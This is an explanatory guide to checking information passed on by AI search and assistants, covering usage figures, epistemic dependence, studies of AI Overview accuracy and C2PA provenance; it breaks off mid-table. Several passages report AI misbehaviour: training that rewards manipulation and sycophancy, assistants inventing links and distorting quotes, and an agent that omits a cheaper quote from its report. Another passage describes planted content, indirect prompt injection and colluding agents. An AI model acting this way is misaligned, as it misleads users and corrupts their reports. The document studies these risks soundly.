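# Verifying information that reaches you through AI systems

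## How AI systems came to stand between people and their sources

An AI intermediary is an AI system that finds, selects, summarises or filters information on its way to a person. Some intermediaries write the answers that appear above search results, and others are chatbots that search the web before replying. Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, such as sorting mail or buying a product, are also intermediaries when they report back, for example in a morning digest. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to produce more text. The information they pass on comes from elsewhere, such as a newspaper, a laboratory or someone's inbox, and the reader usually sees little of how it reached them.

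Long before AI systems, search engines stood partly between people and their sources. A person typed a few words, the engine ranked pages, and the person opened some of them and drew a conclusion. In May 2024 Google began to put an AI Overview, an answer written by AI, above the list of pages (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025, *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency*). Google has since added AI Mode, a separate AI search feature in which people enter one prompt after another. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's AI agents will soon handle tasks such as bookings and purchases inside Search.

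### How many people use them

Usage figures for AI search depend on who measures them. Google reports more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, but Overviews appear unrequested, so the figure probably includes many people who scrolled past them. AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users by Google's count, but Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, puts it at only 6.8% of searches in October, using data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb.

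Surveys measure more directly what people read. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in February. The Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, studied news use through a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers people who get news from AI.

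| Use | Figure | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overviews, monthly users | over 2.5 billion | June 2026 | Google, via EconoTimes |
| AI Mode, monthly users | over 1 billion | June 2026 | Google, via EconoTimes |
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 1.2 billion | September 2026 | OpenAI, via EconoTimes |
| Gemini app, monthly users | over 1 billion (650 million a year earlier) | October 2026 | Alphabet, via Rijo |
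| US adults who read AI summaries in search | 60% | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults who search for information with chatbots | about 40% | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US adults who get news from chatbots | 13% | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| People worldwide who use chatbots for news each week | 10% (7% in 2025) | 2026 | Reuters Institute |
| People worldwide whose main news source is AI | 1% | 2026 | Reuters Institute |

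Most people encounter AI-generated information as summaries on search pages, and many never chose to use them. Another 10% of the Americans in Pew's survey were not sure whether they had read one. Only a minority of people get news through chatbots. Press Gazette notes that this use is not growing in Britain or the United States, and that the growth is mostly in Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of those who don't use them.

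### One question, step by step

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether a heat pump would cost less to run than the gas boiler now in the house.

The system may answer from what the model learned in training, in which case there is no page to check. More often it turns the question into one or more search queries and fetches web pages or documents, a step called retrieval. The wording of the query affects which pages come back, so "heat pump savings" and "heat pump running costs" give different results. EconoTimes reports that since August 2026 website owners everywhere have been able to keep their sites out of Google's AI search features, so a consumer magazine that had tested forty heat pumps and opted out would contribute nothing to the Overview. The homeowner sees the question and perhaps a list of the pages fetched, but nobody sees a list of the pages that retrieval missed.

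The system then selects which of the fetched pages to use, perhaps a handful out of twenty. These may disagree, as when a manufacturer promises large savings and a field trial found modest ones. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that how current models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque. The homeowner can see that three of the four pages cited belong to companies that sell heat pumps, but usually can't see the pages the system read and dropped.

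A summary can leave out the conditions under which a finding holds. The field trial may have found savings only in well-insulated houses on a cheap night tariff, but a two-sentence summary might give the average saving without those conditions. Readers can still find them by following the link to the trial report. A summary can also change "could cut bills" to "cuts bills". Pattison and colleagues argue that AI answers tend to drop qualifiers like "might" and "may", though they offer this as an observation and give no count. A reader who never opens the source can't tell that it included a qualifier.

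Placement on the page decides what most people take away. People read the opening sentence, but the links may sit in a drop-down that few of them open. Pew's researchers examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025 and found, according to EconoTimes, that people clicked a conventional result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. The comparison does not prove that the summary kept people from clicking, since Google may show summaries mainly for questions that a short answer settles.

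An agent also acts on the user's behalf. The homeowner says "get me three quotes and book the best", and the system contacts installers, compares offers and signs up for a survey of the house. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists research, purchases and dealings with third parties among the actions that give agents more scope to influence people. The homeowner then reads an account of events written by the system that took part in them. If the agent leaves out an installer who quoted less, the homeowner can't tell from the report, although a confirmation email or a bank statement may record some of what happened.

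Search, filtering, synthesis and presentation are not new individually, but *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes as new the possibility that AI systems combine them in a single interface. The paper connects this to source monitoring, the psychologists' term for how people remember and judge where information came from. Someone who read four web pages may recall that an optimistic figure came from a manufacturer, whereas someone who read one paragraph from an AI recalls that "the AI said so".

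### Epistemic dependence

Relying on such a paragraph can be reasonable. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone or something else for beliefs one cannot fully check, can be rational. A patient who has no evidence that a drug works may still have good reasons to think that the doctor has some. Hardwig held that these second-hand reasons can be enough, and that a layperson who insists on working everything out alone will often hold worse-founded beliefs than one who defers. Experts also depend on others, since no member of a large scientific team can check every part of the team's result.

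Under this argument, the patient still needs reasons, but about the doctor rather than the drug. In later work, which Marchal and colleagues cite, Hardwig gave two: that the expert speaks truthfully, and that the expert recognises the limits of their own expertise. Through peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty, institutions give a layperson grounds for trust that do not depend on understanding the subject.

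An AI intermediary lengthens the chain. The homeowner depends on the system, the system on a web page, and the page on engineers who put meters on heat pumps. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes the model as a reliable transmitter of information whose reasons somebody else worked out, with no reflective grasp of those reasons. Hila worries that people who get correct results this way lose the incentive to understand them, and that a society of such people produces less understanding overall. Even if the description is right, the worry may not apply to every case, since a passenger doesn't need to know why a train leaves at 8:15. It is more serious when the reader will have to defend the belief or notice when it has gone out of date.

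*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) names an extreme form of reliance on AI, in which a person endorses a claim primarily because an AI system endorsed it. The paper distinguishes assisted cases, in which the system supplies reasons and comparisons that the person works through, from automated ones. Hardwig's defence of deference covers both, provided the person has grounds to trust the system, but what could count as grounds is much less settled for a chatbot than for a doctor.

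Dependence on AI also differs in scale. Hardwig's patient and the neighbour have different doctors, and two doctors who trained separately seldom make the same mistake at the same time. A few AI models relay information from thousands of sources to hundreds of millions of people, so one mistake can reach all of them at once. When people repeat that mistake, it can seem independently confirmed. If the homeowner hears the same thing about heat pumps from five neighbours who all asked the same assistant, their answers amount to one opinion rather than five. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes how the defaults of a few models gain the credibility of many separate human speakers and circulate where ordinary scrutiny of sources cannot reach them.

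*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says that relying on a shared AI adviser could create a "monoculture of advice". It argues that a population needs people who decide differently in order to catch errors, and that a shared adviser reduces those differences even when its advice is good. It acknowledges that researchers have not studied the risk adequately. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* adds the political concern that authority over what people believe becomes concentrated in the companies that provide the models.

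### Honest error and manipulation

An answer can mislead the homeowner because the system misread a table or because someone wants to sell a heat pump. Misreading the table is an honest error, which whoever runs the system would have wanted to avoid. The sales effort is steering, which means pushing a user towards a belief or choice that serves someone else's aim, whether or not this is disclosed. Steering becomes manipulation when it bypasses a person's reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts to shape opinions, and identifies the harm as bypassing rational decision-making. By that definition, a labelled advertisement is steering but not necessarily manipulation.

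Readers can rarely tell from one wrong sentence whether an AI system misread its source or was steering them. A long run of errors might show which, because misreadings tend to scatter while steering leans one way. But even a consistent lean is weak evidence of steering. Pattison and colleagues point out that models favour canonical, English-language and majority viewpoints because their training data do, which produces a steady tilt that nobody asked for. Manipulation also doesn't require falsehoods. An answer could manipulate a reader by listing four real advantages of heat pumps and omitting the one drawback that applies to their house.

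Manipulation can start in four places, and the evidence of it lies somewhere different each time.

The company that trains a model can slant its answers through the training data, the behaviour it rewards, or standing instructions to the model. The evidence is in the company's own files. Pattison and colleagues use the term "institutional opacity" for the decision to keep data sources, training methods and test procedures private. The influence may also be unplanned. In *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that development pipelines contain mechanisms of hidden influence, which social dynamics then amplify.

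A company that deploys the system or advertises through it has a plainer motive. A shop can use another firm's model in its own chat window and instruct it to favour certain brands. Google already sells advertising against AI Overviews, and Pattison and colleagues consider it unclear how promotional payments may come to affect the answers themselves. Rijo quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing the plan for AI in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". This shows a motive and an opportunity, but it is not evidence that anyone has paid to influence the content of an Overview. Experiments can test whether users would notice if someone did.

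Outsiders can also plant content for retrieval to pick up. Marchal and colleagues describe how an attacker can slip misleading material into the documents a system searches, or hide instructions in a web page for the model to follow when it reads the page, which is called indirect prompt injection. They also foresee agents colluding to publish what looks like several independent sources. Businesses already sell milder versions of this, as an industry forms around AI answers like the one that helps websites climb search rankings. Users have a somewhat better chance of detecting planted content than of detecting problems in the developer's files, because the answer sometimes cites the planted page.

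Finally, a model can acquire an aim that nobody chose to give it. Many developers have people rate or compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People sometimes prefer flattery or a confident tone to accuracy, and training then rewards those qualities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such methods may reward models for manipulating users. It also cites studies in which developers trained models directly on whether they convinced users, and the models became more persuasive. Because an aim acquired this way isn't written in any contract or instruction, finding it requires testing how the model behaves or examining its internal workings.

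### Two accounts from 2026

Marchal and colleagues, eight researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, name three properties an AI system would need to deserve trust as a source of knowledge. First, it must be competent, which for them means more than getting facts right. It should also distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keep its answers consistent as the world changes. For example, a system updated with the name of a new pope should also revise other statements that depended on the old one. Second, it must be falsifiable, meaning that it makes claims in a form that others can prove wrong. Third, it should behave as a good human informant does, being honest about the limits of its knowledge and ready to revise what it has said.

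Of the demands Marchal and colleagues make, falsifiability would help the homeowner most. They want a system to be able to report, on request, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. An answer about heat pumps could then include the electricity price at which it would stop being true. They also want supporting infrastructure, such as signed records of where content came from, credentials that identify an agent and its owner, and "knowledge sanctuaries", which are collections of vetted material under human care.

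The researchers acknowledge two obstacles. A model's written reasoning may be a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached, so an audit trail in the model's own words proves little. People may also skip an explanation if it is long, or trust the answer more just because it has one. The paper is a proposal and tests none of its remedies. Still, researchers inside Google have described a standard to which outsiders can hold Google's products.

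*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose thirty authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, identifies three mechanisms by which AI could weaken a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which includes deliberate misuse and unintended effects such as sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user. The second is cognitive offloading, or handing over thinking to a machine, which Yang and colleagues consider different in kind from what earlier technologies allowed. The third is feedback loops, in which models learn from human writing, people then write and decide with the help of models, and later models learn from the result. Yang and colleagues hold that these loops already make ideas more alike, and that the three mechanisms probably strengthen one another. They also think AI could improve people's beliefs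 to an unprecedented degree, but that this won't happen by default.

The evidence on persuasion, offloading and feedback loops is uneven. On persuasion, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tailoring a message to the individual adds about three percentage points in some studies and little or nothing in others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers it not yet established that human-like chatbot design causes lasting offloading. It cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse at critical thinking, but this is a correlation, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. On feedback loops, *The social consequences of AI delegation* calls the long-run effects on human behaviour unknown. It also argues that a developer can filter machine-written text out of a training set but cannot restore the independence of people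 whose habits AI has already shaped.

Marchal and colleagues count on people and institutions to use an audit trail when they get one, but fewer people will do so if Yang and colleagues are right about offloading.

### The reply from editors and search rankings

A sceptic can answer that people have always depended on intermediaries. Editors chose which events became news. Search engines ranked pages by secret formulas, and almost no one saw a page on the tenth screen of results. Gutoreva and colleagues take the point further back, to writing and arithmetic, outside aids that reorganised human thinking without ruining it. Pattison and colleagues grant that web search was never free of these problems.

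The reply is right about dependence, and also that AI users don't accept everything they are told. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is. In the 27 markets where it asked about clicking, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which is roughly four in ten of the chatbot users. They were also more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify information. These figures are self-reported, come from a group unusually interested in news, and seem at odds with the low click rates Pew measured in search. An intermediary can even reduce dependence on somebody else. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that sits in on a meeting with a lawyer or broker, explains the jargon and flags a conflict of interest.

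Older intermediaries left more for others to inspect than AI assistants do. A search engine might rank a manufacturer's page above a field trial, but it showed both links with their names, and each page kept its own words. An editor printed the same front page for every reader, so a rival paper or an annoyed subscriber could point to it and complain. An assistant can write an answer for one homeowner and give the neighbour different words the next day. No rival sees the homeowner's answer, so if the homeowner doesn't open the links and check it against them, probably nobody will.

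## Checking an answer against the sources it cites

The homeowner who opens the links can learn a good deal without knowing anything about heating. Comparing an answer with its cited pages shows only whether the pages contain what the answer attributes to them, so an answer can pass this check and still be false. But a layperson can do it just by reading, and it catches many of the mistakes AI systems make.

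### The procedure

It helps to save an answer before checking it, because the same search may not produce it again. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared pairs of AI Overviews that Google wrote for the same search on different days. Only 0.06% of the pairs had identical wording, and 0.24% cited the same set of pages. A check therefore applies only to the answer the reader saw.

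The next step is to split the answer into single claims, each stating one fact that a page could confirm or refute. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for this step that work just as well by hand. Each claim should make sense on its own, so "it" becomes "the heat pump". Attributions stay, since "the manufacturer says the pump lasts 20 years" and "the pump lasts 20 years" need different evidence. Advice and praise are left out, because no page can prove that a product is impressive. Even short answers contain many claims. An Overview of a few sentences about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams pick new players, produced 13.

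The next step is to open the cited page, starting with the link beside the sentence if there is one. Google's links sometimes include a snippet of the cited passage, and many browsers jump straight to it, but the paragraph above or below may contain conditions on the finding.

Some links fail at this point. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes the results of the 1,600 queries. The researchers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search would trace to the original within its first three results, but the tools still invented links, cited copied versions of articles, and tended to guess when they should have declined to answer. Paid versions gave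 confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. The test is now mostly of historical interest, because the tools have changed and it measured whether they could find a passage's source, not whether they could report a page accurately. When Xu and colleagues collected the pages behind AI Overviews in spring 2026, they got text from more than 99% of those they tried, so invented links are probably rare there.

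With the page open, a reader can mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. For example, the homeowner's answer might read: "A field trial of 40 homes found that heat pumps cut heating bills by 18% and coped well with freezing weather. Most owners recover the cost within eight years." Its only link is to the report on the trial.

| Claim | What the trial report contains | Mark |
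| --- | --- | --- |
| The trial covered 40 homes | Forty homes took part | Supported |
| Heat pumps cut heating bills by 18% | Energy use fell by 18%, bills by 6% | Contradicted |
| Heat pumps coped well with freezing weather | The pumps ran all winter, with no separate figures for cold days | Supported, but loosely |
| Most owners recover the cost within eight years | Nothing about recovering the cost | Not addressed |

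The mistake about bills is easy to miss because a reader who searches the page for "18%" will find it. Xu and colleagues told the AI model that did their checking to confirm that each number belongs to the right thing.

A claim marked "not addressed" may still be true. The figure of eight years may come from a page that the system read but didn't cite, or from its training, or the system may have made it up. AI systems also sometimes wrongly treat a page's failure to mention a claim as a denial of it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example. Perplexity, an AI search tool, found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

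The last step is to reread the page for what the answer left out. If the savings held only in well-insulated houses, checking the answer claim by claim won't reveal that, since the answer doesn't mention insulation. An answer can also mislead by omitting a date or who said something. The EBU and BBC describe an answer in which Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. The cited page was an interview in which a politician gave that opinion.

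Quotations are the quickest thing to check because their exact words should appear in the source. In the broadcasters' study, 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes had significant problems with them. A union leader had told the BBC that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted this as "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation".

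### How often claims fail in AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, automated the claim-by-claim part of this procedure to check more answers than any reader could. For 40 days from 13 March 2026, their program collected the searches trending on Google in the United States, entered them into Google 55,393 times in all, and saved every AI Overview that appeared along with the text of the pages it cited. Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with all the pages its Overview cited.

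| Result | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cited page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% | The time the 2026 Oscars would end, which a page gave only for 2025 |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page has 2023, another 2024) |
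| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it without entering orbit) |
| No cited page addresses it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

So 4.1% of claims conflicted with at least one cited page, and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. Together these make up the 11% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported.

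Two people checked the model's work. They reviewed 1,379 of the claims it had extracted and found only 24 badly formed, but it had missed about a sixth of the facts in the Overviews. In the NFL example, it listed ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters but left out ESPN, which the Overview names first. The reviewers also judged 100 of the claims themselves and agreed with the model's verdict on 98. On the other two, the model had been too generous. That sample included only 20 claims from each row of the table. The supported rows make up 89% of all claims, so even a small share of bad claims among them would noticeably raise the total, and the 40 verdicts checked from those rows are too few to rule that out. Still, a reader could reasonably paste an answer and the text of the pages it cites into a chatbot, ask for the same verdicts, and then look for facts it skipped.

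Some of the 11% isn't Google's fault. The researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which Overviews often cite. On the most generous assumption, that those pages supported every contradicted or unaddressed claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Also, only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported, mainly because weather pages had changed between when Google wrote the forecast and when the program fetched the page.

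In another respect the method was lenient, because a claim passed if any page cited in the Overview supported it, and the median Overview in the study cited eight pages. A reader who follows only the link beside a sentence may not find the fact there, even though it appears on another cited page.

The average also may not apply to the homeowner's search, because about half of the searches studied were about sport, which is a common trending topic. The cited sources supported 94.8% of claims for health searches, the highest share of any topic. For shopping, the share was about 86% after the researchers excluded a search about live product availability, but that figure comes from only about two dozen Overviews.

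### Why good sources do not vouch for the answer

A natural shortcut is to check only whether the cited sites are reputable. Xu and colleagues scored the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines expert and public ratings (Reuters has 1.0, Facebook about 0.4). Cited pages averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same screen. The score covers only about 60% of the cited pages, and a different measure, based on links between news sites, showed no clear difference. On the whole, though, Google seems to choose decent sources.

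They nevertheless report that source quality and claim support were largely independent. The figures by topic fit this only roughly. Sports Overviews cited some of the best-rated sites, but their claims had only about average support. Claims in health Overviews were better supported than those in science Overviews, even though the health sources were rated slightly lower. But shopping Overviews were low on both measures.

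A site's rating reflects the care its writers took. Even with good sources, the model that writes the answer can merge two pages, attach a number to the wrong noun or add a fact from its training. More than half of the unsupported claims in the study were facts that no cited page mentioned.

The broadcasters' study includes many faulty citations to reputable sources. Gemini, Google's assistant, cited the White House for the statement that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page described tariffs meant to punish the two countries for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but it used only three of them, and the rest included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such links "ceremonial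 citations". A long list of them may also make readers trust an answer more, even if they don't open any of the links.

### From single claims to whole answers

People read answers, and an 11% failure rate for claims sounds milder than it is. The median Overview in the study contained 12 claims. If each claim had an 11% chance of failing, and one failure told nothing about the next, the chance that all 12 were supported would be 0.89 multiplied by itself 12 times:

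0.89¹² ≈ 0.25

Three answers in four would then contain at least one unsupported claim.

Errors aren't independent, however. When retrieval returns the wrong page or the model misinterprets the question, several claims go wrong together. In the extreme case, all the errors would be in 11% of the answers and the other 89% would be fully supported. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of Overviews were fully supported, which is between that 89% and the 25% expected if errors were independent. Clustering and differences in length probably both account for part of the difference from 25%. Overviews contained between 0 and 64 claims, and an answer with three claims is far more likely to be fully supported than one with thirty.

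Clustering also produces more answers that are mostly unsupported. If unsupported claims occurred independently, a 12-claim answer would have more than half its claims unsupported about once in 10,000 answers. In the study, 2.7% of Overviews had fewer than half their claims supported, and 64 had none supported. Very short answers explain some of this too, because a one-claim answer has no support if that claim fails.

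Someone checking by hand who finds one unsupported claim has reason to keep checking, because the Overviews with any unsupported claims had about two and a half on average. A quick spot check is also unreliable. If an answer has 12 claims and two are unsupported, a reader who checks three at random will miss both about 55% of the time.

### The broadcasters' test of whole answers

The EBU and BBC study rated each answer as a whole. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Some broadcasters added their own questions, bringing the total to about 3,000 answers. The main figures come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The 271 journalists who rated the answers didn't know which assistant had written each one.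 They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, slant that the cited source did not contain, and whether a non-expert would have enough context. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and the other criteria had a similar threshold.

By that standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common failure, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others. Many of these were sourcing problems, since 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page that a reader could check.

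The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". According to the study, this may have led Gemini to write "according to" a broadcaster without linking to it, so people who ask without such a request might see this less often. The raters also had a stake in the result because they work for organisations whose reporting AI companies use. One of those organisations, CBC/Radio-Canada, is among the Canadian media suing OpenAI. However, the questions came from what audiences had searched for, and nobody picked them to make the assistants fail.

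The 45% figure has spread more widely than its definition. In the headline of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU says this happens "45% of the time". But the 45% also includes accurate answers that have no links, and those answers don't misrepresent anything.

The BBC's results suggest some improvement. In its own smaller test, on answers from December 2024, 51% had significant problems, compared with 37% of its share of the answers in the 2025 round. The comparison is loose because it rests on a few hundred answers and the earlier test used paid versions of some of the assistants. The EBU wrote in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect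 public service media* (2026) still quoted the October figures. ChatGPT's free version had moved to a newer model before the study was published, so the study's figures are best read as a record of mid-2025.

The 11% is a share of claims and the 45% is a share of answers, so the two figures don't show that AI answers became four times better in a year. Counted by answer, 58% of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked had at least one unsupported claim, which is higher than the broadcasters' 45%. This doesn't show that Overviews are worse than chatbots either, because a trivial slip was enough to count against an Overview, while the broadcasters' figure left out minor problems.

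The two studies also looked for different faults. Xu and colleagues checked only the claims that appeared in each answer, so they couldn't detect missing context, and every Overview they collected had at least one link. The broadcasters counted missing context and missing links as failures, and they judged accuracy against the facts on the day as well as the cited page. The 11% is therefore the better starting point for estimating how likely a particular sentence is to lack support, while the 45% is closer to what a reader needs if they will read an answer about the news without checking it.

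### Few people click, and the page may be wrong

Checking an answer against its sources requires opening them, which people rarely do. The click rates that EconoTimes reported come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, which used data on 900 US adults. People who saw an AI summary clicked a link in it on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits, compared with 16% when there was no summary.

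Pew may have missed some clicks. It had people's browsing records from March 2025 but not the screens they saw, so it ran the same searches again in April and checked whether the next page each person visited matched one of up to three links in the summary. The count would be wrong if an Overview had changed by April or if someone had clicked its fourth link. However, when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which pushes the figure up.

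People say they click links far more often than Pew's count suggests. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click the links, and another 37% said they sometimes do. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey by the polling firm Ipsos for a publishers' association, in which 34% said they would click at least one link in a Google search with an Overview, and 26% in a ChatGPT answer. Part of the gap arises because Pew counted visits, and a person who checks only the one answer in fifty that matters might truthfully say they click links. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, since people tend to overstate habits they think they ought to have.

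In a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. This is clearer evidence than Pew's comparison that the summaries themselves keep people from clicking. Habit may add to this. Reeves writes that in the Ipsos survey, around a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode about once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users.

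A claim can be supported by the page it cites and still be false, so opening every link is not enough. Asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The BBC article it cited did report one, but the article dated from 2006. A reader could catch that error by checking the date. Errors are harder to catch when the page is recent but mistaken, when it is satirical, or when someone planted it for AI systems to find. Perplexity drew on a satirical column to explain why people dislike Tesla, without indicating that the column was satire. Gemini used two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy to answer a question about how long Vladimir Putin has been president. The evaluator complained that none of them mentioned the two constitutional changes that had worked in Putin's favour. Checking the answer against those pages would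 not have revealed that it omitted the changes too.

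## Checking where an image, recording or text came from

An AI answer may cite a page that uses a photograph as evidence, and reading the page won't show whether the photograph is genuine. Suppose the homeowner's answer links to an installer's page with a picture of a heat pump deep in snow, its display showing −20°C. An image generator could have made the picture in seconds, possibly with no visible flaws. Besides looking at the picture, the homeowner can check its provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed. That record may be attached to the file, hidden in the content as a signal, or kept only in a database.

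### How a Content Credential works

Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, attached to the file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, compares them to a nutrition label in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026).

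Suppose the installer used a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a list of statements about the picture, such as the camera's make and model, the time, perhaps the location, and that a lens rather than an AI model produced the image. It then computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's bytes. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, so the code ties the statements to this exact file. The camera signs the statements and the hash using the same technique as internet banking. It makes the signature with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the private key can make one that passes.

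If the installer later crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the program can add a record of the crop, compute a new hash and sign again. The file then carries a chain of records.

A signature is little use unless the reader knows whose it is, because anyone can create a key and put any name on it. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, therefore bases trust on the identity of the signer. C2PA keeps a list of trusted certificates, the digital documents that link a key to a name, and vets products before they go on the list. The signer is usually a tool, such as a camera, an editing program or an image generator. A newspaper that wants its own name on a picture adds a second signed statement, which software can check against IPTC's list of verified news publishers. IPTC confirms only that these organisations publish news and doesn't judge whether the news is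 true.

### What a checker can return

To check a picture, the homeowner downloads the file and loads it into a verifier such as IPTC's Origin Verify. Browsers don't display credentials unless the user installs a plug-in. LinkedIn marks signed images with a small "cr" pin but removes the credentials from the copy it displays, so a verifier won't find any in a picture saved from LinkedIn.

Checkers use the word "valid" in two ways. In the standard software library, a record is "valid" if its signature and hash are in order, and "trusted" if the signer is also on a trust list, according to docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, which reports a survey of news sites by its Metawatch tool, uses "valid" for the library's "trusted" and groups failures by cause.

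| Result | What the checker found | How to read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | Signature and hash in order, signer on the list | A known signer made these statements, and the file hasn't changed since |
| Valid, unknown signer | Signature and hash in order, signer not on the list | The file hasn't changed, but the name on the record needs other evidence |
| Modified | Signature in order, hash doesn't match the file | The file changed after signing, typically because a website recompressed it |
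| Expired | The signer's certificate has run out | The checker can't confirm the signer |
| Invalid for another reason | The record is damaged or breaks the standard's rules | The record can't support any conclusion |
| No credential | No record in the file | Almost nothing, at present |

A "modified" result can mean that someone forged the file or only that a server shrank the image, and software can't distinguish the two. An expired certificate isn't necessarily suspicious either. C2PA recommends a trusted time-stamp, which lets a checker confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the signer used it.

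A trusted result on the snow photograph would prove that a known camera or program signed it and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the pump was heating the house or that the display was accurate. IPTC says that credentials do not indicate whether content is true. The signature also shows that nobody has tampered with the signer's statements in the record, but not that those statements were honest or complete when the signer made them.

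### Watermarks and fingerprint databases

Websites and apps often strip a file's metadata, the descriptive information that travels with it, including any credential. A watermark lasts longer because it is hidden in the content itself, as a signal that a detector can read. Google's SynthID changes the pixels of an image or video, or the frequencies of a sound recording, by amounts too small for people to notice. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it usually copies the signal too.

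A fingerprint leaves the content untouched. Software computes a code from the picture and stores it in a registry, often beside a copy of the credential. Unlike the hash in a credential, this code changes only slightly after a small edit, so a cropped or recoloured copy can still match the original record. The method works only if someone registered the original. Both watermarks and fingerprints rely on statistics, and IPTC warns that they sometimes miss a match or report a false one. It suggests storing a small version of the original so that a person can compare it with the copy.

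| What happens to the picture | Credential in the file | Watermark | Fingerprint in a registry |
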